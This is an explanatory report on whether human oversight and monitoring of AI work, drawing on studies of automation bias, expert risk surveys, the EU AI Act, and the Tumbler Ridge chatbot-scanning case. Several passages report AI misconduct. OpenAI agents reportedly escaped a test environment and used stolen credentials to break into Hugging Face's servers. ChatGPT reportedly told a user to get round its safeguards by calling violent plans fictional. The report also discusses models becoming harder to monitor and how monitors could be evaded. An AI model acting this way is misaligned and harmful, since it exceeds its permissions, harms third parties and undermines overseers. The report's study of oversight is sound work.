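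A third of the professionals had no AI help, a third received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no detectable difference. Professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, they favoured men and Germans.

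Yet the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more money by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Still, the advice the professionals did take was enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination.

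In a summary of the study, the Commission's policy researchers concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025). That is a fair reading, but the overseers may still have reduced the harm. Because they followed the generic AI so loosely, their choices were probably less biased against women than the AI's recommendations, but they were more biased than the choices of professionals without AI. So how we judge oversight depends on whether the alternative is an AI system deciding alone or no AI at all.

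Other overseers have followed biased advice more closely. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 Americans screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices mirrored the AI's racial bias, even when that bias was moderate. Bias fell by only 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious bias.

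### When a human check improves accuracy

A reviewer improves accuracy by correcting more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of loan decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of its mistakes but overturns 2% of its correct decisions. In 1,000 decisions, the reviewer fixes 50 and spoils 18, so errors fall from 100 to 68. If a better system gets only 1% wrong and the reviewer's rates stay the same, the reviewer fixes 5 and spoils about 20, so errors rise from 10 to about 25.

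These rates are invented, but the rule holds for any rates. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. The check improves accuracy only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. With the better system, the check improves accuracy only if the reviewer overturns fewer than about one correct decision in 200.

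Reviewers have the best chance of meeting this condition when they know something the AI does not. For example, a loan officer might learn that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw only the facts the AI had used, so they had little to add. Some said in interviews that they added value by judging a candidate's particular situation, which the experiment gave them no chance to do. Combining two opinions on the same evidence can also help if their errors differ. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* reports that senior clinicians were right 96.8% of the time alone and 98.1% of the time when researchers averaged the clinicians' confidence with the AI's.

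Reviewers also need time to check an AI's output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent over ten minutes on each case. A bank employee approving 200 loans in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each.

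Authority matters because a reviewer may see a problem and still let it pass. Professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests above their own view of fairness. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. This is partly unavoidable in lending. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays but not whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so a reviewer could be too strict for years without discovering it.

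Some researchers suggest that people check only certain cases. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the study of 227 radiologists, proposes letting AI read the scans it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians. That would limit how many of the AI's correct answers people can change to wrong ones, but dividing the work has risks too. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI that withheld some of its predictions, which reduced the harm from bad advice overall but led clinicians to miss more of the conditions they were looking for.

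### What Article 14 of the AI Act assumes

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on human overseers. Under Article 14, their job is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after a system has met the law's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Overseers are expected to catch the errors that earlier safeguards missed, which may well be the hardest to notice.

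The article makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for designing or specifying the oversight measures. It also requires overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to protect them from it. Bad advice influenced the physicians in Pakistan even though they had trained in evaluating AI output, and it influenced the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment even though they knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

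Compliance is hard to test because Article 14 requires effective oversight without specifying how effective it must be. If recruiters catch 40% of the errors in a trial, an auditor cannot tell from the law whether that is enough. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so auditors may not agree on which outputs were errors. A software update or a change of staff could also invalidate an old result. They warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible.

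A trial that counted only the errors overseers caught would also be misleading. The reviewer in the loan example catches half of each system's mistakes but makes the better system worse. Auditors would need to include correct outputs in the test and compare the final decisions with those of the AI alone.

### Accuracy or accountability

The public's demand for oversight probably rests partly on too much faith in human checking. People who say AI is not reliable enough without oversight presumably expect oversight to make it more reliable, which it often fails to do. European lawmakers built the same expectation into Article 14, and the AI experts interviewed by Jensen and colleagues also widely supported human oversight. If this expectation is a mistake, it is one that experts and the public share. Specialists who run experiments on how people use AI have the most reason to doubt that oversight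 works.

A Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came close to separating the desire for accuracy from other motives. It asked 1,397 Americans whom they would rely on to read medical scans if it were proven that an AI tool was more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose a human alone, and 81% chose both. Those who chose a human alone were willing to give up some accuracy. The 81% may not have been, because the question did not mention that adding a person can make the result less accurate, and they might reasonably have expected two opinions to be better than one, as they were for the birds.

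Opinions of AI also depend on what people compare it with. *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, from the University of Exeter, describes a study of how people judge the risk of discrimination in public-sector hiring. Participants who had first thought about the limits of human decision-makers viewed AI more favorably. Some people who want a human to decide may therefore want one who is careful and impartial.

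Some reasons for wanting a person involved are unrelated to accuracy. A person can refuse an unlawful order, explain a decision, and be dismissed or prosecuted for a bad one. People may also think that a fair procedure includes a hearing before another human being. None of the experiments measured these benefits or involved weapons, so their results cannot refute an argument for human control over lethal force that rests on such reasons.

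A person who approves whatever the machine recommends provides little accountability. Green and Chen cite a warning that automation can act as a "moral buffer", making people feel less responsible for the results. The organisation may also blame an employee who had neither the time nor the power to object. People who want oversight for accountability therefore have as much reason to care about the reviewer's working conditions as people who want it for accuracy.

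A right of appeal could serve both aims for many civilian decisions. If people appeal mainly when they have good grounds, errors will be much more common among appealed cases than among all decisions. Suppose the better loan system, which is wrong 1% of the time overall, is wrong in 20% of appealed cases. In 1,000 appeals, the same reviewer would fix 100 wrong decisions and spoil 16 correct ones, and applicants could supply facts that the AI never had. Appeals would not correct errors in the applicant's favour, since few people complain about a loan they should not have received. They also would not help with lethal force, where a human has to intervene before the decision takes effect.

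## How experts judge the tools and where their judgment can fail

Tools that monitor AI models are harder to assess than human review of loan decisions, where researchers can count how many bad decisions a reviewer corrects. Many monitoring techniques are new and, according to AISI, their limits are poorly understood, so decisions about these tools depend heavily on specialists' judgment. Specialists broadly agree that oversight of AI models works fairly well today and is likely to get harder, but they disagree about which methods will keep working. They may overlook harms that are hard to count, be overconfident outside their field, or see less danger in their employer's products.

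### What a panel of risk specialists said

The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 panellists about 24 risks over three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. Panellists saw the group's answers and one another's anonymous comments, and could change their own ratings in the later rounds. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and reading the comments can clear up misunderstandings of a question. Few panellists worked for companies developing the most advanced models.

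Panellists estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Panellists gave two sets of estimates, one assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are and one assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective steps to reduce the risks.

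Two of the 24 risks are about oversight. "Governance failure" means rules and oversight mechanisms do not keep up with AI. "Lack of transparency or interpretability" means people cannot understand how an AI system reaches its decisions, which makes errors hard to find and correct. More panellists claimed expertise in these two risks than in any others, but neither was among the five rated most severe or the five most often named as a top concern. Dangerous AI capabilities, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power were on both lists.

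The panel still gave governance failure about a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changes, and a chance of between 5% and 10% with pragmatic steps. The 14% is slightly higher than the panel's figure for false information (12.8%), which ranked among the five most severe risks because the ranking used average severity.

Oversight failures may have ranked below other risks partly because they cause harm through those risks. One panellist thought a lack of transparency had no meaningful effect on society in itself, since other items on the list already covered its consequences. Another gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe because it leads to other harms, such as unsafe deployment. If a monitor fails to detect an AI agent attacking a hospital's computers, one specialist may count the damage as a cyberattack and another as an oversight failure, even though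 they agree on what happened. This overlap is one reason the researchers warn against adding the 24 probabilities together, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

The study provides little evidence about harm from the tools. The researchers did not ask which safeguards would work, what they would cost or what side effects they would have. They also described "pragmatic" steps only briefly, so one panellist may have pictured better monitors and another stricter laws. The panel's answers suggest that weak oversight could be very dangerous, but a company can't use them to decide whether a particular scanner is worth the loss of privacy.

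### Where oversight specialists agree

AISI asked more directly about the tools when it interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, charities and universities for a report published in May 2026. It concluded from the interviews and existing research that current techniques largely work for today's models but rely on features that future models may not have. For example, monitors can read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. The methods that might replace today's techniques are not ready. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. Pollsters rarely ask the public about this risk.

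The experts disagreed about several questions that affect which tools a company should rely on:

- whether future models will do their reasoning internally, where people can't read it
- whether it is enough to watch what a model does and block or undo suspicious actions
- whether a model's behaviour in a honeypot, a test that tempts it to misbehave, is good evidence of how it will behave in use
- whether a model trained to be honest and open about its reasoning will stay that way after release

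Two specialists could agree that oversight is getting harder and still give a company opposite advice. One who trusts action monitoring might recommend releasing a model with a strong monitor attached. The other might want better evidence that the model is safe before anyone uses it, and might not count honeypot results as such evidence.

### Harms that are hard to count

The risk professionals surveyed in 1979 scored hazards almost entirely by annual deaths. The Delphi researchers tried to avoid such a narrow measure by defining severity for ten kinds of harm, including damage to rights, privacy and democracy. Their scale shows how hard it is to avoid a narrow measure when judging oversight tools.

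For human and civil rights, the lowest level covers minor inconveniences, and the next covers significant restrictions on thousands of people. A wrongful arrest after a false alarm is much worse than an inconvenience, but it happens to one person, so it has no obvious place on the scale. For privacy, the levels depend mostly on how many people a data breach affects, and more than a million counts as severe. A scanner that checks hundreds of millions of users' conversations involves no breach if it is working as intended, so one expert could rate its effect on privacy as negligible, while another, going by the number of people, could rate it as severe.

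Numbers can also make a harm look worse than it is. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion, around the threshold for a catastrophe. Yet this could happen while society as a whole was flourishing.

The researchers acknowledge that panellists may have concentrated on harms that are easy to quantify, such as financial loss. Overreliance on AI, which includes the automation bias that weakens human oversight, may be an example. It ranked 20th out of 24 risks for severity but eighth when panellists chose the three that worried them most. The researchers suggest that the severity scale may have missed something panellists cared about. But the difference could also arise because only panellists who claimed the relevant expertise rated a risk's severity, while all panellists could choose any risk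 as a top worry, including those they knew less about.

Some of the harm from usage monitoring leaves no record, such as the posts and messages that people in YouGov's poll held back for fear of the government. An expert who judges a scanner by its wrongful bans and arrests will not count the person who decided not to ask a chatbot about an abortion. Laypeople can't measure this harm any better, but they may be more likely to mention it because they experience it.

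### Judging outside one's own field

Few people know every subject relevant to a chatbot scanner, but an expert on one may sound equally confident about the others. For instance, most of the machine-learning specialists in Field's survey knew little or nothing about scalable oversight, though a journalist could fairly have called any of them an AI expert.

The Delphi researchers tried to limit this problem by asking people to rate severity only in areas they knew, but panellists decided for themselves which areas those were. The 272 panellists made 2,296 claims of expertise, an average of more than eight of the 24 risks each. A person can know several closely related risks well, but the list runs from cyberattacks to environmental damage and unemployment, so some panellists may have had only a general knowledge of a few of the risks they rated.

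People slightly removed from a technology may be more certain about it than the people who build it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a finding from the sociology of technology. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie called it the "certainty trough" after studying nuclear missile guidance systems. The engineers who worked on them knew how much could go wrong, while people who relied on their results had fewer doubts. The same could happen with an AI monitor. The engineer who built it may remember every test it failed, while the manager who decides to use it may have seen only a summary of the results, in which it caught 95% of attacks.

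Experts can also misjudge questions within their own field. In a study published in 1976, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven leading geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could be built before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. The study covered only one embankment, so the engineers may all have made the same mistake. But soil mechanics was already an established science, and specialists in AI monitoring have much less experience to draw on.

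### The pull of employer and role

Surveys of toxicologists provide some of the best-known evidence that experts' views vary with their employer. For *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed laypeople and members of the US-based Society of Toxicology. Toxicologists who worked in industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than those in universities and government did. A repeat of the survey in Canada, published in 1995, broadly confirmed the original results.

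The toxicologists also disagreed sharply about whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people. This matters because employers probably have the most influence where the evidence is open to interpretation. Few toxicologists would dispute a measured dose, but they must rely partly on judgment to decide whether a tumour in a rat means danger for a person. Similarly, researchers can record exactly what a model did in a honeypot test and still disagree about what it will do for a customer, and a company that wants to release the model benefits from the more hopeful answer.

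Neither these survey results nor Pew's split between university and company experts shows why employees in industry see less risk. The pattern is a reason to ask where an expert works, but not to assume the expert is wrong.

The effect could be stronger for people who assess AI oversight tools they have built. An industry toxicologist may be judging chemicals that other companies make, whereas an engineer who evaluates their own company's monitor is judging their own work and perhaps their colleagues'. Sjöberg's finding that experts give much lower ratings to risks they are responsible for managing is consistent with this. Independent checks are also harder, because a university laboratory can usually buy a chemical and test it but can't buy a chatbot company's scanner or the conversations the scanner has flagged.

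A chemical company benefits when its product looks safe. A company that sells AI monitors benefits when its monitors look reliable, but also when AI models look dangerous, because that danger is why customers need monitors. The same may be true of a safety team that has to justify its budget. So we should expect the builders of oversight tools to underestimate the tools' failures, but not necessarily the dangers of AI.

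AI risk specialists may also be unusually worried about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, most of them at universities or other research organisations. Only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence as their biggest worry about AI. The risk specialists on the Delphi panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The two results are compatible, because a catastrophe could be a loss of $100 billion, which is far short of human extinction, and a person can take a risk seriously without ranking it first. But consulting only one of these groups would give a very different impression of what experts fear. The Delphi researchers warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled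 forecasters do.

The AI researchers were closer to the public on harms. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks, compared with 57% in a 2023 survey of the British public. Yet when both groups chose from a list of possible harms, they had the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers came from many countries and the public sample only from Britain, so small differences between them mean little. But the results, like Pew's, suggest that specialists are optimistic about AI more because they expect benefits than because they are indifferent to its harms.

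### How freely insiders can speak

Even a specialist with accurate views about a company's oversight tools may not be able to share them. In October 2026 OpenAI defended dismissing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

The dispute followed an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

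Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to a letter the three researchers published, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

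OpenAI disputes this. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It gave no further details of the violations.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. Companies have good reasons to keep some information about oversight secret, since an attacker who knows how a monitor works may be able to evade it. OpenAI also let METR investigate an embarrassing incident and publish its findings, which a company determined to silence criticism would probably not have done.

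However, whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking. An employee who doesn't know what the three researchers did wrong can't easily tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are safe, so the cautious choice is to say less. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Nobody has measured whether this happened, and one case can't show how common such pressure is across the industry, but it gives outsiders a reason not to treat employees' silence about a tool as a sign that it works.

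Anonymous surveys can solve part of this problem. A company employee on the Delphi panel could give a high risk rating without their employer finding out. But the employee could not support the rating with a confidential incident report, so other panellists would have had little reason to give it more weight than anyone else's.

### What insiders know

A strong argument for listening to company experts despite these pressures is that they have information nobody else has. They can see how many conversations a scanner flags, how many of those the reviewers dismiss, and how unreleased models behave in tests. One Delphi panellist observed that developers are usually the only people with full technical insight into a model's internals. A university researcher without this information may be impartial but still badly wrong about how often a scanner makes mistakes.

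But a company's experts have much better evidence about a scanner's false alarms than about its misses. Staff can review the conversations it flagged and estimate how many were false alarms. Somebody planning violence whom the scanner missed looks like any other user until there is an attack or a tip-off. In the earlier invented example, the scanner missed 8 planners among 800 million users. If staff read the conversations of 100,000 unflagged users chosen at random, they would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding even one of those planners, and they would invade the privacy of 100,000 people to try. Staff can test the scanner on invented threats instead, but real attackers may write differently.

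Much of the insiders' advantage comes from access, which a company can share. OpenAI did so when it brought in METR, and AISI tests leading models before their release. Outside evaluators can then examine evidence that only employees used to see, without relying on the company for their salaries. But they still rely on it for access, and an evaluator who publishes a harsh report may worry about being refused next time.

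## A deployed case: chatbot scanning and the decision to call the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia, and the company banned the account without telling the police. About eight months later, the teenager killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Canadian ministers judged the tool by this known miss and thought OpenAI should have passed the warning on. Several legal scholars worried more about what would follow if companies began reporting far more of their users, including false alarms, which nobody had counted.

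### From a flagged account to a shooting

The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's software flagged her conversations several times that June, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that she had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. Some employees thought the messages pointed to real-life violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian police, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*.

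The company banned the account. It decided that the case fell below its referral threshold and did not contact the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which its rules required for a referral.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return missed it, and the company discovered the account only after her name became public.

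On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. When the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had known about the earlier conversations, Solomon summoned the company's safety team to Ottawa.

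O'Leary's letter came two days after that meeting. She wrote that under its newer rules, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found the account today. The criteria had become more flexible, and mental health and behavioural experts helped assess difficult cases. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of how readily its software flags violence.

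O'Leary said the company had begun revising its criteria "several months ago", so it may have loosened them before the shooting. She did not say whether staff had reviewed the accounts they had banned under the old criteria. When a company lowers its threshold for reporting, the users it previously decided not to report are an obvious group to review.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California. On 3 December a judge there ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives.

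Some of the conversations had already reached the press. According to the magazine Mother Jones, ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get round its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If so, the chatbot showed her how to make her messages look like those of a novelist drafting a scene about a school shooting, which would make them harder for reviewers to judge. The lawsuits therefore concern ChatGPT's replies as well as the decision not to call the police. The judge said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

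### Whether a report would have prevented the shooting

Ministers treated the shooting as a failure of OpenAI's procedures. The Logic reported that Sean Fraser, the justice minister, saw "systemic issues" in how the company judged whether a threat was credible and imminent, and said that doing this properly could prevent future tragedies. But BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that the ministers and the company did not discuss the details of the case when they met, because the police were still investigating. The ministers knew about the shooting and roughly what the rules were, but they could not assess the messages at the meeting.

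The software flagged a future killer months before the attack. The failure came later, when people read the messages and decided they did not meet the threshold for referring the case to the police. According to OpenAI, a looser threshold would have led to a referral.

How the police would have responded to a referral is much less certain. Van Rootselaar had a history of mental health contacts with the police, according to Newsday. A report about gun violence might have led officers to ask about weapons in the home. Or they might have visited, found no crime and left, more than six months before the attack.

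The court case that lawyers cite most often in this debate involved a warning that failed to prevent a killing. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, the legal scholar Anat Lior (2026) describes how Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient at a University of California hospital, said he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. His doctors notified the campus police, but no one warned Tarasoff. The officers found Poddar rational, got him to promise to stay away from her and let him go, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people in Tarasoff's position.

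A single case also cannot show how often the reviewers were wrong. They may have debated many similar accounts that month whose owners never hurt anybody. To judge their record, an outsider would need to count how many owners of the accounts OpenAI banned for violent content in, say, June 2025 went on to attack someone. If one in three did, the old threshold would look reckless, but if only one in 10,000 did, a rule that reported all of them to the police would be hard to defend.

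### What a lower threshold would cost

An invented example shows how scanning and human review combine. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning violence. The scanner catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. Reviewers read every flagged conversation. Of the people flagged, they refer half of the planners and 1% of the harmless users to the police.

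| Stage | Planners | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| Use the chatbot | 100 | About 100 million |
| Flagged by the scanner | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Referred to the police | 45 | About 100 |

Fewer than one in 100 flagged users is a planner, compared with almost one in three of those referred to the police. Human review therefore spares about 9,900 harmless people a referral, though a stranger has still read their conversations.

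The police never hear about 55 of the planners. The scanner missed 10 of them, and reviewers read the messages of the other 45 but decided not to refer them. If real systems work anything like this, most misses will resemble Tumbler Ridge, and journalists investigating an attack will often find that someone at the company had seen the messages. That alone would not show that the reviewers were careless, because any threshold that avoids referring most harmless users will also leave some planners unreported.

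Now suppose the company lowers its threshold, and reviewers refer 80% of the flagged planners and 5% of the flagged harmless users. The company then reports about 72 planners and 500 harmless people to the police, and the number of missed planners falls from 55 to 28. The change adds 27 planners and 400 harmless people, or about 15 harmless people for each additional planner, compared with about two per planner under the stricter threshold. The ratio rises because reviewers had already referred the clearest cases and must now choose among more ambiguous ones.

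Whether 15 is too many depends partly on what happens to those people. If an officer calls and apologises, most of the public would probably consider the harm small. The harm would be much greater if armed police came to the door at night, or if the report stayed on file and came up when the person applied for a job. The benefit is also uncertain, since some people who plan violence never carry it out and the police cannot stop everyone who does.

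The example also leaves out how people react to the rule. People planning violence who know that the company reports threats may avoid the chatbot or disguise what they write, as Van Rootselaar reportedly did. The scanner would then catch a smaller share of them, while the number of harmless users it flags might not fall.

### Why misses are easier to see than false alarms

The people who died at Tumbler Ridge are known by name and have a memorial. Their families can sue, and a court can make the company hand over what its staff read. A false alarm rarely leaves a comparable record. Someone the police question by mistake has good reason to keep quiet, and a user whose messages a reviewer reads and dismisses may never find out. Successes are also hard to see, because if a referral leads the police to take away a teenager's guns, nobody can be sure there would otherwise have been a shooting.

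Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, also affects how people judge the warning signs. Lior writes that the signs "were clear", but the same article describes predicting violence as difficult even for trained psychotherapists. A reader who knows what Van Rootselaar did will find her messages far more alarming than the same messages from a stranger. The reviewers had to judge them without that knowledge, and OpenAI points out that people also discuss violence in fictional, historical and political contexts.

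Some employees wanted to call the police at the time, so hindsight is not the whole explanation. Their view is evidence that a careful reader could see the danger, but its strength depends on how often the same employees had urged a report about somebody who turned out to be harmless. If they did so every week, being right once is weak evidence of good judgment.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist accepts that, in hindsight, reporting the user to the police would have been better than a ban, but he thinks people should judge OpenAI by its process and whether it followed that process. This standard avoids blaming reviewers for not acting on facts they could not have known, but a company can faithfully follow a bad process. OpenAI appears to have applied its rule as written, and the rule required signs of planning that a user might never put into a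 chat.

Misses also hurt a company more than false alarms do, at least after an attack. OpenAI's miss led to lawsuits, a summons from ministers and a public apology. Ministers are less likely to notice when police visit a harmless user. The company therefore has a strong reason to report more people, whatever the right balance is, and the changes it has published since the shooting are mostly in that direction.

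The public can still rationally worry about misses. Eight deaths are far worse than eight mistaken police visits, and a person could know all the figures and still want a lower threshold. But people who have seen only the deaths cannot tell how many mistaken visits a lower threshold would cause. Scholars who warn about false alarms have a similar problem, because nobody has identified or counted the people they predict will be harmed.

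### Who should set the threshold

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called OpenAI's promises "cold comfort" for the people of Tumbler Ridge. He argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when missing them has no apparent consequences, and asked for national rules (Osman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*). Eby's objection is to companies setting the threshold themselves, so it would apply even if OpenAI had chosen a sensible one.

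Giansante, like the former OpenAI investigator Tim Marple, compares chatbot companies with banks. She adds that health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat. AI companies have no comparable duty in Canada, so they decide in private whether to report a threat and face no legal penalty for deciding badly. The comparison with banks is imperfect because a bank can check a transfer's amount and recipient, while a chatbot company has to work out what a person meant.

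Geist would first require companies to publish their standards for reporting users, along with yearly totals of what they pass to the authorities. If those standards proved too strict, the government could then write uniform ones. Geist fears that a legal duty to report with a low threshold would expose harmless users to police investigations and encourage companies to watch their customers more closely. He also doubts the duty would stop at chatbots, since technology companies carry people's emails, text messages and stored documents too.

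Child protection reporting offers a model for the yearly totals. American law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material but not threats of violence, as The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* explains. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. If the company also published a count of violence referrals, the public would learn how often it calls the police, but would learn the error rate only if the police also reported what they found.

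Lior favours a narrow legal duty. Most American states now require or permit therapists to act on serious threats, and Lior thinks similar rules could apply to AI companies, which owe their users less confidentiality than therapists owe patients. Applying them would be difficult because violent talk in a chat often has no clear target, whereas Poddar's victim was identifiable. A chatbot may also have hundreds of millions of users, compared with a therapist's dozens of patients, so even rare mistakes would affect many people.

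A broad duty could also lead companies to scan fewer conversations, since they would be liable for whatever they knew. In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance, but would still limit the duty to cases that software has flagged and a person has reviewed, as happened with Van Rootselaar's account.

*Between 988 and 911*, from New York University's Center on Tech Policy, separates what a company does about a user from what it tells the government. Under its proposal, companies would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the authorities after a person had reviewed them. They would have discretion over content that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct some users in crisis to 988, the American crisis line. Each company would have to publish and follow a policy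 on escalating violent cases, but would have no general duty to monitor its users.

Publishing such a policy might not have changed the decision in June 2025. OpenAI was already using a similar test for referral, and its reviewers concluded that the account did not meet it. The case would probably have been left to the company's discretion, and the company could still have chosen a ban. But a published policy would have let outsiders see the threshold before anybody died and argue that it was too high. It would not have satisfied Eby, because the company would still have written the policy.

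### Where Canadian law stands

Canada has no law that requires an AI company to alert the police when its systems detect a dangerous user. In response, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026, but Parliament has not yet passed it. The bill follows Geist's approach more closely than Eby's.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a chatbot to break off the conversation immediately if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and then direct the user to a crisis service where a person could respond. The same rule covers suicide and self-harm. The rule might do little about a user who presents a plan as fiction, because that user has not openly expressed an intention.

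The bill's chatbot provisions would require each company to tell a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, what criteria, "if any", it uses to decide when to notify the police. The company would also have to report how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The provisions do not require companies to notify the police, and the words "if any" apparently allow a company to comply by telling the regulator that it has no criteria.

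The public would see less than the regulator. The published version must omit the circumstances of each notification and any other details that could harm an investigation. Companies may also withhold confidential commercial or technical information, and some might try to use this exemption to keep their criteria secret. Some secrecy may be justified, as it is for monitors.

The bill would let the government issue regulations on how chatbots must deal with users who express an intention to kill, and these might include a duty to report. As written, though, the bill does not include the reporting requirement that 77% of Canadians favoured in the Angus Reid poll.

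The bill is still some way from taking effect. By 5 December, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition member who told Parliament that, by the government's estimates, the new regulator would probably need 12 to 18 months or more before it could set rules or give guidance.

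Other authorities have already acted. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company is challenging the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). The negligence suits could also lead a California court to rule on OpenAI's duty to the victims before Canada's Parliament has settled the company's obligations to the police.

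### Reading chats to improve the product

Safety is only one reason for people at an AI company to read users' conversations. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read users' ChatGPT conversations and grade the chatbot's replies. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that some of the material included sensitive personal details. One person who worked with the conversations doubted that users knew people were reading them. Part of the work was to make ChatGPT less inclined to flatter and agree with its users, so it may have made the product safer as well as more appealing.

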